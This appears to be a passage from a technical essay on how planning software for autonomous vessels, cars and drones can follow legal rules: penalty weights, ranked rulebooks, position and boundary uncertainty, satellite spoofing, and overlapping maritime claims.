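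Planning software often needs simple shapes, which can make a hard constraint less accurate. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) covers irregular areas of shallow water with circles because its collision method already treats obstacles as discs. In two test areas, the circles covered 33% and 30% more area than the shallows. A finer grid reduced the excess to 23% and 25%. The extra area provides a safety margin around a reef, but around a legal zone it would close water where the vessel is free to sail and survey.

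### Putting a price on violations

With a penalty of λ km for each kilometre in breach, the direct route totals 100 + 40λ km and the detour totals 180 km. At λ = 1, the direct route totals 140 km, so the planner takes it. At λ = 3, it totals 220 km, so the planner takes the detour. The two are equal when 40λ = 80, so the choice flips at λ = 2. The penalty λ is the number of extra kilometres the operator is willing to sail to avoid one kilometre of violation.

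The penalty at which the choice flips depends on the geography, not on how serious the breach is. If the detour were 400 km, the extra distance would be 300 km and the choice would flip at λ = 7.5. A penalty of 3 would keep the vessel out of the contested water on the first voyage but send it straight through on the second, although A's law is the same for both. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, cite this dependence on the scenario as one of the main drawbacks of weights, along with the effort of tuning them.

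It is also unclear how to set λ. An operator might base it on the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. In the running example, B patrols the water and A does not, so A would seldom catch anyone. The expected fine for breaking A's law would then be close to zero, and the planner would in effect obey whichever state patrolled more. Some operators may want that, but they should choose it openly rather than let it follow from a formula for fines.

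Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements, partly because of accountability. They write about training neural networks, but the formula is the same. A constraint states a level that the system must meet, so relaxing it visibly changes the requirement. Lowering a penalty also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. If an engineer changes λ from 2.5 to 1.5, the vessel starts sailing through the contested water, and the change log may show only an adjusted parameter.

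A weighted sum can also miss reasonable compromises, whatever the weight. Suppose there is a third route of 145 km, with 20 km in breach. Its weighted sum is 145 + 20λ, which is lower than the direct route's only if λ is above 2.25 and lower than the detour's only if λ is below 1.75. No value of λ meets both conditions, so the planner will never choose this route. If the operator instead set a limit of 25 km in breach, the planner would choose it.

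Penalties can also be slow to tune. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero. Finding a penalty that achieved this took seven full training runs, while a method that used the limit directly needed one. Replanning a vessel's route takes much less computation than retraining a network, so slow tuning is a weaker objection to using penalties there.

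Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for preferences, such as an operator's wish to stay well clear of A's zone even where the law doesn't require it. A planner can also combine the two methods. The method in *Hybrid Many-Objective Optimization in Probabilistic Mission Design* (Kohaut, Hohmann and colleagues, 2025) generates drone routes that balance legal compliance against energy use and other objectives, then applies a separate check that can reject a route for insufficient compliance.

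### Ranking the rules

Minimum-violation planning is used when every plan that reaches the goal breaks some rule. The survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses the term for minimizing the penalties for broken rules, but many minimum-violation planners also rank the rules so that no gain on a lower-ranked rule can justify breaking a higher-ranked one.

An early version for vehicles comes from Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*. They had in mind a car that should stay in the right lane but finds the lane blocked. Their planner works in three steps:

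1. Keep only the plans that reach the goal.
2. Among those, keep the plans with the least serious violations, comparing the most important group of rules first.
3. Among those, choose the fastest.

Within each group of similarly important rules, the planner multiplies the time spent in breach of each rule by that rule's weight and adds up the results. It can therefore trade off one rule against another only within the same group.

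If the vessel ranks A's law above distance, the direct route scores (40, 100), the 145 km route scores (20, 145) and the detour scores (0, 180). The planner compares the first numbers and chooses the detour, as it would under a hard constraint, however long the detour was. Ranking differs from a hard constraint only when no plan has a first number of zero.

A strict ranking can also give absurd results. Halder and colleagues compare the scores (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). The first wins because it is 0.001 lower on the more important rule. If the numbers were kilometres in breach and extra kilometres sailed, the vessel would sail 98 km further to avoid one metre in A's zone.

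Their solution is to group violations into bands. For the vessel, the bands might be zero, up to 1 km, 1 to 5 km, and more than 5 km. Zero has a band of its own, so the planner never treats a small breach as compliance. Routes in the same band count as equal, so the planner can use the lower rules to choose between them. This also has a drawback, since a vessel might travel 4.9 km in breach instead of 1.1 km to shorten its route slightly. A lawyer should therefore help choose the bands.

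Bands also let the designer turn a ranking into a single score. Suppose the violation bands run from 0 to 3 and the distance bands from 0 to 99. If the planner multiplies the violation band by 100 and adds the distance band, even the longest route without a breach scores 99, which is less than the 100 for the smallest breach. The score therefore ranks routes by violation first and distance second. Halder and colleagues use powers of two in the same way. They tested their method with twelve ranked rules in 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. It took 0.38 seconds on average, against 4.9 seconds for a method that optimized the rules one after another. The slower method also failed to find a solution in 51.3% of the scenarios.

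### Rules without an agreed order

A complete ranking requires someone to decide the order of every pair of rules, but a rulebook can leave some pairs unordered. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, define a rule as a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, and a rulebook as a set of rules with a partial order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on a higher-ranked rule.

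Some outcomes are then incomparable. If A forbade the report that B requires, and the rulebook did not rank the two laws, a plan with a report would be neither better nor worse than a plan without one. Censi and colleagues consider this useful because it lets the developer decide details that the specification leaves open. In contested water, it would also let the developer make the most sensitive decision of the voyage, so the choice rule has to come first.

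Rulebooks can also be built in layers. Censi and colleagues suggest an international rulebook for rules that apply everywhere, with regional additions such as which side of the road to drive on. They prove that adding a rule with the lowest priority never reverses an existing preference between two outcomes, but adding one higher up may do so. For a vessel, this suggests adding international safety rules first, then the coastal state's law, and distance last. A developer who adds distance too early will have to insert A's permit law above it, which may invalidate earlier test results.

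The ranking can also determine who gets hurt. In one of their tests, a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second detected two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, too close to avoid both. When the rulebook ranked all collisions equally, the planned path swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to slow down before the impact. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority over avoiding those that others caused, the planned path stayed in its lane, even though the car would hit the other vehicle at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues conclude that regulators should set such priorities after public debate, and that engineers should not choose them on their own.

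They estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups. Their production system had about 15 rules at the time.

### When the detour closes

Suppose that a storm closes the detour before the vessel leaves P, so the direct route is the only way to reach Q.

| Treatment | Detour open | Detour closed |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Detour | No permitted route; the vessel stays at P |
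| Priced, λ = 1 | Direct route, cost 140 | Direct route, cost 140 |
| Priced, λ = 3 | Detour, cost 180 | Direct route, cost 220 |
| Ranked, arrival above A's law | Detour | Direct route, with as few kilometres in breach as possible |
| Ranked, A's law above arrival | Detour | The vessel stays at P |

The result for λ = 3 may surprise an operator who tested the planner only with the detour open. In those tests, the vessel stayed out of the contested water because a lower-scoring route was available. With the detour closed, any finite penalty leads to the same breach if the vessel has to reach Q. The designer can avoid this by letting the planner cancel the voyage at a fixed penalty. If that penalty is 500 km, the vessel leaves only if 100 + 40λ is below 500, which means λ below 10. The decision then depends on two invented numbers, λ and the cancellation penalty, instead of one.

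When rules are ranked, the result depends on where the task ranks among them. Reyes Castro and colleagues put arrival first, which makes more sense for a car stuck behind an obstacle in traffic than for a survey vessel, which can usually wait in harbour without harming anyone. A developer who copies a planner from road driving may also copy this ranking.

Putting the task low in the ranking can create the opposite problem. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a car that faces a parked vehicle and two pedestrians and cannot satisfy all its rules. The planner first relaxed the lowest-ranked rule, a minimum speed. It then planned to stop behind the parked vehicle, which broke no other rule but might have left the car there indefinitely. The researchers therefore also relaxed the rules on lane keeping and comfort, and the car drove around the obstacle.

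A hard constraint can trap a vessel if the detour closes while it is already in A's zone. Every leg that starts there is in breach, including those that lead out, so a planner that removes them all can only stop the vessel, which keeps it in breach. The repair duty to leave solves this only if the designer exempts exit legs from the constraint.

The best plan may be the direct route with the survey instruments off, since then A's permit rule might not apply. A planner will find this option only if the designers let it control the instruments as well as the course.

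If the plan includes a deliberate breach, Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automated verification system approve it first. Without approval, the vehicle carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

### A test with a robot arm

Waldner and colleagues used simulation to compare a hard constraint with a penalty for violations. A robot arm pushed a 9 cm cube across a grid of three by three cells, each about 13 cm wide. The centre cell was off limits. In each of eight tasks, the cube started in an outer cell and had to reach the opposite one, so the straight path always crossed the centre. The researchers ran each task 50 times with small variations, for 400 runs per agent.

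A sign could change the law during a run. When it turned yellow, the robot had to move the cube to a yellow cell to check in. If the cube had stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turned green and the centre opened. Otherwise, the sign turned red and the robot had to stop.

The software did not know the cube's true position. It had a camera image and readings from the arm, and a learned model predicted where each push would leave the cube. Three agents used the same planner and differed only in how they treated a push that the model expected to be illegal:

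- One agent removed it from the plan.
- Another added a penalty equal to 6.7 cm of progress, or half a cell.
- The third ignored the law.

| Agent | Reached the goal | Kept the whole cube out of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Removed forbidden steps | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Priced them | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Ignored the law | 99.8% | 11.3% |

The last column covers only the ban on the centre cell. Under the full set of rules, the agent that removed forbidden steps complied in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as the agent without legal rules. As its formula implies, the agent given a penalty crossed the centre whenever the model predicted that the shortcut was worth more than the penalty. It reached the goal far more often but broke the ban in more than half of its runs.

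The agent that removed forbidden steps also responded to the sign. It took 7.4% of its chances to move the cube into the centre when the centre was closed, compared with 53.5% when the sign was green.

The agent with a hard constraint broke the law in more than a third of its runs because the constraint applied to predicted positions, and the predictions were often wrong. The average error was 3.1 cm, or 23% of a cell. One error in ten exceeded half a cell, and one in a hundred exceeded 19 cm, more than a whole cell. A push that looked legal in the plan could therefore leave part of the cube in the centre.

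Two further tests support this explanation. Adding a 4 cm safety margin to the outline that the planner checked raised compliance to 88.7%, and the agent also reached the goal more often. When the planner used the cube's true position from the simulator, it complied in 93% of runs. Most of the failures therefore came from perception, while the legal reasoning worked as intended. The margin helped the agent reach the goal because a breach could turn the sign red and stop the robot. An operator at sea can't count on the same benefit, since a vessel that breaks A's law in water that A doesn't patrol may finish its voyage undisturbed.

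The errors also created false duties. The rule base contained a repair duty to leave the centre cell. For the agent that removed forbidden steps, the engine derived this duty 129 times, but the cube was in the centre in only 61 of those cases. The other 68 (53%) rested on false readings. For the priced agent, 57 of 141 were false. The equivalent at sea would be a vessel that abandons its survey to leave a zone it never entered. Compliance statistics would not record the abandoned survey, because the vessel broke no rule.

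### One rule, four compliance rates

The compliance figures also depend on how "in the centre cell" is defined. Waldner and colleagues rescored compliance with the ban under four readings of that phrase, using the recorded runs of the agent that removed forbidden steps.

| When the rule applies | Only the cube's midpoint counts | Any part of the cube counts |
|---|---|---|
| Along the whole path | 94.8% | 65.5% |
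| Only where the cube comes to rest | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The strictest and most lenient readings of the rule differed by 32.3 percentage points. The spread was 23.2 points for the priced agent and 23.9 for the agent without law. The researchers discovered how many readings the rule had only when they had to enforce it. They recommend that each rule specify the measurement its drafters intended.

This affects how a regulator should read any compliance claim, because a manufacturer could truthfully report either 97.8% or 65.5% for the same behaviour. A needs to state officially whether its permit law covers the vessel's whole track or only its logged positions. If A and B publish different measurements, the operator has to calculate compliance separately for each.

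### What the grid leaves out

The experiment is good evidence that a legal rule base can steer a planner, and that perception errors can undo much of the benefit. It provides less evidence about borders, because the grid had one lawmaker and nobody disputed its authority over the centre cell. The sign showed clearly which law was in force, whereas in contested water two claimants assert different laws.

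An average error of 23% of a cell would correspond to more than 9 km on the 40 km contested stretch, far worse than normal satellite navigation, so a real vessel would probably do better in the middle of a zone and make most of its errors close to the line. The planner planned only three pushes ahead, while an operator chooses between a 100 km route and a 180 km route before departure. The planner also took 12.5 seconds per push, which would be acceptable for choosing a sea route but not for avoiding another ship at close range.

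Finally, the factor of 5.9 is partly due to the design of the tasks. Every straight path crossed the forbidden cell, so an agent without the legal layer was almost certain to enter it. On a map where most routes stay clear of disputed water, the same layer would make a smaller difference.

### Driving law and collision rules at sea

Planners for self-driving cars must handle many more rules than the robot arm, but they rarely need to determine whose rules apply. Manas and colleagues discuss cars that cross a border mainly as a problem of switching rule sets. Turning right at a red light is legal in most US states and illegal in some other countries, so the software should load the new rules and keep its decision logic. This works because a road normally has one traffic code at a time, but in the contested water, replacing A's rules with B's would hide A's claim.

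Research on driving offers a useful way to record exceptions. One system that Manas and colleagues describe has a basic rule against crossing a solid line and a separate layer that lets a car cross it cautiously to pass a stalled vehicle. When the car crosses the line, the log shows both the breach and the exception that justified it. A vessel that enters A's zone to escape a storm should leave the same kind of record. The survey also warns that most research covers only part of the traffic code, and that nobody has a reliable way to test rare situations where several obscure rules interact.

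The international collision regulations at sea (COLREGs) are the easiest law for a planner to use in disputed water, because the duty to give way does not depend on who owns the water. Patil and colleagues encode these rules as hard constraints. For each nearby ship, their planner works out which velocities would lead to a collision, then blocks the side on which the rules forbid passing. It chooses the permitted velocity closest to the preferred one. In two simulated encounters, the vessel stayed at least 552 metres from other ships, and each calculation took less than 6 milliseconds. If no permitted velocity remains, the vessel stops, which can itself raise a legal question in a foreign territorial sea.

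*Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) reports ten head-on and ten crossing encounters without a collision or a rule violation. Each vessel predicted what the other would do, so in the head-on encounter shown, each planned to make half of the manoeuvre. These results are encouraging but limited to encounters between two vessels, the situation the collision rules were written for.

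With three vessels, the rules can conflict. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, give the example of a ship being overtaken by one vessel while another crosses its path. It must hold its course and speed for the overtaking vessel and turn to starboard for the crossing one. The regulations put avoiding a collision above strict compliance but don't specify which of the other rules takes priority. Even for ordinary encounters, *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) lists interpreting the regulations and translating them into algorithms as a continuing challenge.

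Lercher and colleagues handle the conflict with a partial order, as in a rulebook. A regulator ranks general concerns such as avoiding collisions, and software derives each vessel's priorities for the situation. Manufacturers can add their own priorities, but the researchers prove that these can only narrow the set of lawful outcomes. In seven encounters with two to four vessels, the software could trace every violation either to another requirement of higher or incomparable priority or to the lack of any manoeuvre that would have satisfied the rule. An investigator could use this to tell whether a breach was unavoidable.

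The method depends on a regulator whose ranking of the rules everyone accepts. States could agree on a ranking of collision rules through the IMO, but A and B have no common authority that could rank A's permit law against B's reporting rule.

Both kinds of rule can also apply to a single manoeuvre. Suppose the survey vessel is passing 500 metres outside A's zone when a crossing ship forces it to turn towards the line. An evasive manoeuvre about as large as those in Patil and colleagues' simulations could use up the whole margin. The planner should rank avoiding the collision above staying out of the zone, switch off the survey instruments before the vessel crosses the line, log the reason for the entry, and plan the shortest safe way out.

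## Errors in position and in the boundary itself

To keep a vessel out of A's zone, planning software needs the positions of the vessel and the zone's edge, and both are estimates. The vessel's receiver is usually wrong by a few metres, while the stored line may be wrong by hundreds of metres because it comes from an old chart or follows a coast that has moved. If the errors are random, the software can calculate the chance that the vessel has crossed the line and keep the vessel a suitable distance from it. The calculation fails if someone is falsifying the vessel's position.

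### Satellite positioning

A satellite-navigation receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites. It needs four because it must calculate four unknowns, which are its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Delays in the atmosphere, reflections from nearby surfaces, and small errors in the satellites' clocks and orbits distort the result. Under an open sky, an ordinary civilian receiver is usually accurate to within several metres. Correction services can reduce the error to a metre or less.

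Satellite positioning signals do not travel through water, so between surfacings an underwater glider has to estimate its position by dead reckoning, using its speed, heading and elapsed time. If the error is 1% of the distance travelled, the glider's position is uncertain by 100 metres after 10 km. A surface vessel that loses satellite reception has the same problem.

Developers should check what an accuracy figure means before using it. The formulas below use the standard deviation σ, the typical size of the error in one direction, but manufacturers often quote the radius of a circle that contains 95% of the measured positions. If the errors are normally distributed and equally large in every direction, σ is that radius divided by about 2.45. Entering the radius as σ will make the safety margin almost two and a half times as wide as intended.

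### Charts on different reference systems

A latitude and longitude identify a place only together with a datum, the model of the Earth's shape and position that the coordinates refer to. Satellite receivers normally use a global datum called WGS 84, while many older charts and treaties use national ones. The datum that Japan used until 2002, for example, differs from WGS 84 by more than 400 metres around Tokyo.

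Software can convert the coordinates if the boundary record names its datum. Otherwise, the whole line may be displaced in one direction, and further readings from the vessel's receiver will not reveal the mistake.

Chart scale also limits accuracy. On a chart at 1:1,000,000, a line half a millimetre wide covers 500 metres of sea. Someone who traces that line can save its coordinates to six decimal places of a degree, a precision of about 10 cm, but the coordinates are no more accurate than the chart.

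### Baselines on a moving coast

The low-water line, which normally serves as the baseline, can move. On a tidal flat that rises by one metre per kilometre, a 10 cm rise in sea level shifts the line about 100 metres inland.

Lawyers have generally read the law of the sea convention as making baselines "ambulatory", meaning that the legal line moves when the coast does, whatever the cause. Vidas and Freestone (2022), in *The Impacts of Sea Level Rise and the Law of the Sea*, note that this reading developed while coasts and sea levels were changing slowly. With faster change, a state could lose a large area of sea. A small island that no longer stayed above high tide would lose its whole territorial sea.

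Pacific states rejected this outcome in the Pacific Islands Forum's *Declaration on Preserving Maritime Zones* (2021). The Forum's members said that they did not intend to update their baselines in response to climate-related sea-level rise, and that their zones would continue to apply "without reduction".

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, later reached a similar conclusion. Its *Final report of the Study Group on sea-level rise* (2025) concludes that no rule obliges states to update baselines, coordinates or outer limits that they have duly deposited with the UN, and no rule prevents states from preserving them. The study group was concerned that moving the lines landward could reopen settled boundaries and give other states rights in what had been the coastal state's EEZ. It also concluded that a state cannot use the doctrine of fundamental change of circumstances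 to escape a maritime boundary treaty.

On 12 October 2026, the UN General Assembly endorsed a declaration on sea-level rise without a vote. Paragraph 20 allows states to maintain or update zones they have established in accordance with the convention. EJIL: Talk!'s *The UN Declaration on Sea Level Rise* (2026) describes this as an intermediate position. The declaration goes further than the International Court of Justice, which found in 2025 only that the convention does not require updates, but it is less firm than the Pacific declaration.

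Software that recalculates the 12-mile limit from new satellite images could therefore use the wrong legal line and place a vessel outside a territorial sea that the coastal state has lawfully preserved. But navigating by the old coastline is dangerous, and the Commission reached its conclusion on charts "without prejudice to issues relating to the safety of navigation". The database needs both the deposited limit for legal tests and the latest surveyed coast for avoiding grounding.

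Some coasts have no deposited line to preserve, because the convention's deposit rule for the territorial sea covers straight baselines but not the ordinary low-water line. Singh reports in *UN adopts sea-level rise declaration* that the declaration also calls for technical support to help states finalize their baselines. Where the legal line is unclear, the cautious choice is to calculate the limit from both the old and the new coast and stay outside whichever limit is further out.

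### The chance of being across the line

Suppose the navigation system places the vessel a distance d outside A's zone, measured at right angles to the edge. The true distance is d + e, where e is the error. The vessel is inside the zone if d + e < 0, that is, if e < −d.

Assume that e follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Dividing by σ gives a standard normal variable, so:

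P(inside) = P(e/σ < −d/σ) = Φ(−d/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of the standard normal distribution below z. If d is 200 metres and σ is 100 metres, the chance is Φ(−2), or 2.3%.

This assumes that the line is exactly where the database puts it. If the line has an independent error, the two variances add, and σ becomes √(σ²vessel + σ²line). With 100 metres for each, the combined σ is about 141 metres, and the chance of being inside rises to Φ(−1.41), or 7.9%.

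| Estimated distance outside the zone | Chance of being inside, σ = 100 m for the vessel only | Chance with an equal error in the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 50% | 50% |
| 100 m | 15.9% | 24.0% |
| 200 m | 2.3% | 7.9% |
| 309 m | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 437 m | Under 0.001% | 0.1% |

An operator can also reverse the formula to find a safety margin. If the operator accepts a 0.1% chance of being inside, the vessel must stay 3.09σ from the boundary, or about 309 metres for σ = 100 metres. This kind of margin raised compliance in the robot-arm experiment.

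A better receiver may not reduce the margin. If the survey vessel's satellite position has a σ of 5 metres but A's line comes from an old chart with a σ of 100 metres, the combined σ is 100.1 metres, and the margin is still about 309 metres. The operator would gain more from finding a better source for the line.

The formula has several weaknesses even when nobody is interfering with the signals:

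- **Constant errors.** An unnoticed datum shift of 100 metres towards the vessel turns a distance of 200 metres into 100, and the chance of being inside rises from 2.3% to 15.9%.
- **Rare large errors.** If one position in 500 is wrong by several kilometres in a random direction, about half of those errors put the vessel inside the zone. They alone use up the whole 0.1% limit.
- **Long exposure.** The formula covers one moment. If a vessel follows the line at 309 metres and its error changes independently 100 times, the chance of being inside at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

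The software also has to decide which way to err, and this depends on the rule. An unnecessary report to B's coast guard does little harm, so the vessel should report as soon as there is a small chance that it has entered B's zone. If it has a permit from A, however, it should switch on its survey instruments only when it is almost certainly inside A's zone, because the neighbouring water may belong to a state that has not given permission.

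### A map of lawful probability

A legal rule often depends on more than one uncertain line. Kohaut and colleagues developed Probabilistic Mission Design (ProMis) to handle this for drones that fly over cities using maps made by volunteers. It has four steps:

1. **Sample variants of the map.** The software makes many copies of the map and moves each feature by a random amount drawn from the map's assumed error. It can also rotate, stretch or skew the features.
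2. **Estimate spatial relations.** For each point, it measures the distance to the nearest road, for example, in every copy. The mean and variance of these distances define a normal distribution. It also estimates the probability that the point lies over a given feature, such as a park.
3. **Combine the relations with rules.** The software writes these results as facts in a probabilistic logic program, next to rules such as "a drone may fly here if it is over a park or within 15 metres of a main road". It then finds every combination of facts that satisfies the rules and adds up their probabilities.
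4. **Output a map.** Each point receives the probability that being there is lawful.

The distance formula lacks the third step. Suppose the survey vessel is 200 metres outside A's stored line, with a σ of 100 metres, and the operator thinks there is a 60% chance that A has granted the permit. The vessel breaks A's law only if it is inside the zone without a permit. If the two uncertainties are independent, the probability that the point is lawful is 1 − 0.023 × 0.4, or about 99.1%. In the middle of the contested water, that probability drops to 60%.

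Kohaut and colleagues mapped one square kilometre of Darmstadt, Germany, using 50 map variants and an assumed error of about 3 metres in each direction. They also applied the same set of rules to a city park, a Baltic bay, a road junction and a railway. This shows that the method can be reused in different places, but not that the resulting flights would be legal, because the researchers wrote simplified rules and assumed the size of the map errors. They acknowledge that the probabilities are meaningful only with data on the map's uncertainty, which a traced boundary often lacks.

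ProMis can also use evidence that a map is out of date. In another test, a vision model compared satellite images from two dates to estimate where something had changed. It found a building missing from OpenStreetMap but overlooked some construction sites. A similar model could warn a vessel that a coast has moved, though the legal limit does not necessarily move with it.

### Approving a whole route

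Deciding whether to approve a whole route is harder than it looks. In a study of drone routes over Paris, Kohaut and colleagues averaged the probabilities at all of a route's waypoints and approved the route if the average exceeded a threshold.

A route's average probability of compliance can be high even when the route is certain to include a breach. Suppose the survey vessel takes a 180 km detour that crosses A's zone for 1.8 km, and every other point is certainly lawful. The average is 99%, so the route passes a 95% threshold although the vessel is sure to break the law. An operator who treats A's law as a hard constraint should use the lowest probability on the route, not the average.

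The Paris study also showed how much permissions matter compared with the path. It measured how often the system rejected routes across all possible thresholds. For routes that balanced compliance with noise, energy use and other goals, switching from a standard licence to an expanded one reduced this measure by about 80%. The study's rules had no time component, so they could not express B's 30-minute reporting deadline.

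### From 42 seconds to a tenth of a second

Early versions of ProMis were too slow to use during a flight. Running time grows in proportion to the number of points, so halving the spacing of a grid quadruples it. Kohaut and colleagues reduced the number of points by sampling more densely where the result was uncertain. This would suit boundaries, since most points are clearly on one side of the line. In Paris, the legal calculation took minutes, but finding good routes took much longer, and the researchers recommended planning routes in advance.

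Kohaut, Flade and colleagues (2026) solved much of this problem in *Right in Time* by storing intermediate results, so that the software recalculates only the parts of the formula that depend on new data. They tested it on about 64 square kilometres of New York, with real ship movements and simulated drones. The older method took about 42 seconds per update, during which a drone at 100 km/h travels more than a kilometre. The new method managed about ten updates per second on a desktop computer, with delays when new ship data came in.

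The speed depends on most of the map staying the same, and the roads, buildings and rules did not change during the test. The test used a fixed grid of 200 by 200 points spaced about 40 metres apart, and the researchers warn that a fixed grid may be inaccurate where fine detail matters. Preparing a very large set of rules can still take a lot of computation.

### Doubt about the vehicle's own motion

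ProMis calculates whether it would be lawful to be at a given point, but wind, currents and imperfect steering can push a vehicle away from the point it is aiming for. This error usually grows with speed.

In *The Constitutional Controller*, Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2025) added position error to the calculation. They recorded test flights of a very small drone and trained a neural network to predict how far it would stray at a given speed, heading and controller setting. They call this prediction the drone's "self-doubt". The controller averages the probability that a position is lawful over all the places where the drone might be. A point just outside a forbidden area therefore scores lower when the drone is flying fast.

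The researchers compared the Constitutional Controller with ProMis in a laboratory course that had a short, risky route through the middle and two longer ones. The drone had to avoid red blocks, keep its distance from yellow ones and slow down over green ones. Each system made 15 flights at each of three speeds. ProMis always took the short route and crashed in 11 of its 45 flights, all at the highest speed. The Constitutional Controller changed its route as the speed increased and never crashed. When it could choose its own speed, it also slowed down for the green blocks.

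The controller's caution was a disadvantage at the middle speed. ProMis took the riskier route and completed every flight, so the controller's safer choice prevented no crashes. The controller also adds a risk penalty of −α log P to the travel time, where P is the lawful probability and α is a weight that the designer sets. The penalty is close to zero when P is near 100% and has no upper limit as P approaches zero. The planner may therefore choose a route with a small risk of a breach to save time, but never one with a certain breach.

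A learned estimate of error is reliable only in conditions similar to those in the training data. The researchers note that each new source of uncertainty may need its own calibration. A vessel trained on records from calm water would underestimate its drift in a strong current.

Both systems treat the rules as given. They can estimate the chance that the survey vessel is inside A's zone, but they do not determine whether A's law or B's is valid there.

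### When someone chooses the error

Satellite signals are very weak when they reach the Earth, so a transmitter on the ground can overpower them. Jamming drowns them in noise and leaves the receiver without a position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals that make the receiver calculate a false position.

Jamming is easier to handle than spoofing because the receiver usually detects the loss of signal. The vessel can then switch to dead reckoning, increase σ as time passes and widen its margin. In a spoofing attack, the receiver may continue to report a small estimated error. Suppose a spoofer shifts the reported position 1 km away from A's zone, so that a vessel 800 metres inside the zone appears to be 200 metres outside it. With σ = 100 metres, the software calculates only a 2.3% chance that the vessel is inside.

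The formula fails against spoofing because it treats e as random, whereas a spoofer chooses e. A larger σ does not fix this, since an attacker who knows the vessel keeps a 309-metre margin can shift the position by 400 metres. ProMis and the Constitutional Controller have the same weakness because both model errors as random.

An attacker can also exploit the legal rules the vessel is programmed to follow. A false position inside A's zone could trigger the duty to leave, and the vessel would then steer in whatever direction the attacker had made look like the way out. In 2013, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to steer a yacht in the Mediterranean off course without setting off its alarms.

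Interference is now common in some regions. In 2025 and 2026, ships and aircraft lost their satellite positions or received false ones in and around the Baltic Sea, the Black Sea, the eastern Mediterranean and the Persian Gulf. Tracking maps wrongly showed some ships on land. In March 2025, the UN agencies for aviation, shipping and telecommunications jointly called on states to protect satellite navigation. Much of the interference occurs near armed conflicts and tense borders, where it is most important to determine which side of a boundary a vessel is on.

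The best defence is a second estimate of position that does not depend on satellites, such as dead reckoning, radar ranges to the coast, or measured depths compared with a chart. Suppose the software raises an alarm whenever the satellite and dead-reckoned positions differ by more than 300 metres, and the error in dead reckoning has a standard deviation of 100 metres. A spoofer who avoids the alarm can move the satellite position at most 300 metres from the dead-reckoned one, so the vessel needs to add 300 metres to its ordinary margin of 309, for a total of about 609 metres.

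This works only if the software does not use the satellite position to correct the dead reckoning. If it does, a spoofer can shift both estimates a few metres at a time, and they will never disagree enough to raise the alarm. Without corrections, however, the error in dead reckoning keeps growing, so the vessel periodically needs a radar fix or another independent check.

In July 2025, the European Union began an operational service that uses digital signatures to let receivers check whether navigation messages come from its Galileo satellites. An attacker can still jam the signals, or record genuine ones and rebroadcast them with a delay.

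### Two positions for one aircraft

Even if an operator is sure where its vehicle was, it may not be able to convince another state. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a Global Hawk, an uncrewed US surveillance aircraft, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the aircraft had entered Iranian airspace, while the United States said it had been in international airspace.

Both governments published positions for the missile strike. The US position was about 34 km from the nearest point on the Iranian coast. The Iranian position was less than 22 km from the coast, within 12 nautical miles. The two points must therefore have been at least 12 km apart, far more than ordinary satellite positioning error can explain. Iran also displayed wreckage it said it had recovered from its own waters. This is weak evidence of where the missile struck, because debris from a high-flying aircraft can travel a long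 way as it falls and then drift in the sea. No court has decided between the two accounts.

Even if Iran and the United States had agreed on the aircraft's track, they could still have disagreed about whether it was inside the limit of Iran's territorial sea, because Iran measures part of that sea from straight baselines that the United States does not accept.

The survey vessel's operator should expect a similar dispute if B's coast guard seizes the vessel near the edge of B's claim. A list of calculated positions is weak evidence because the operator could have edited it. The vessel should also record the raw satellite measurements, the radar images, the dead-reckoning data and the version of the boundary it used. It should send digitally signed copies to shore during the voyage, since B may keep the onboard computer. The signatures can show that nobody changed the records after signing,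 but a court would still have to judge whether the signals were genuine.

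## Choosing whose rules to follow where claims overlap

Even if the survey vessel knew its own position and both states' lines exactly, the direct route would still cross 40 km of water that A and B both claim, so its software needs a choice rule to decide whose rules to follow. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on designing AI systems to follow the law, suggests that software could work out the applicable jurisdiction from live location data, information about the user or operator, and agreements that name a governing law, then look up the rules in a regularly updated database. In the contested water, however, both states claim the vessel's location. The paper also raises the question of who has the authority to determine the jurisdiction: legislators, courts, developers or users.

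No one appears to have published a route planner that models rival claims to sovereignty. Ship planners such as the one by Patil and colleagues deal with other vessels, shallow water and restricted channels. The closest work is *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025), which uses a formal logic of arguments to adapt a British self-driving car for the US market. It represents conflicts between rules, such as driving on the left and driving on the right, and can rank the rules by importance. But nobody disputes which country's rules apply on which road. The six choice rules below therefore come from legal and mapping practice, and engineers have not tested them at sea.

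### A court that declined to choose

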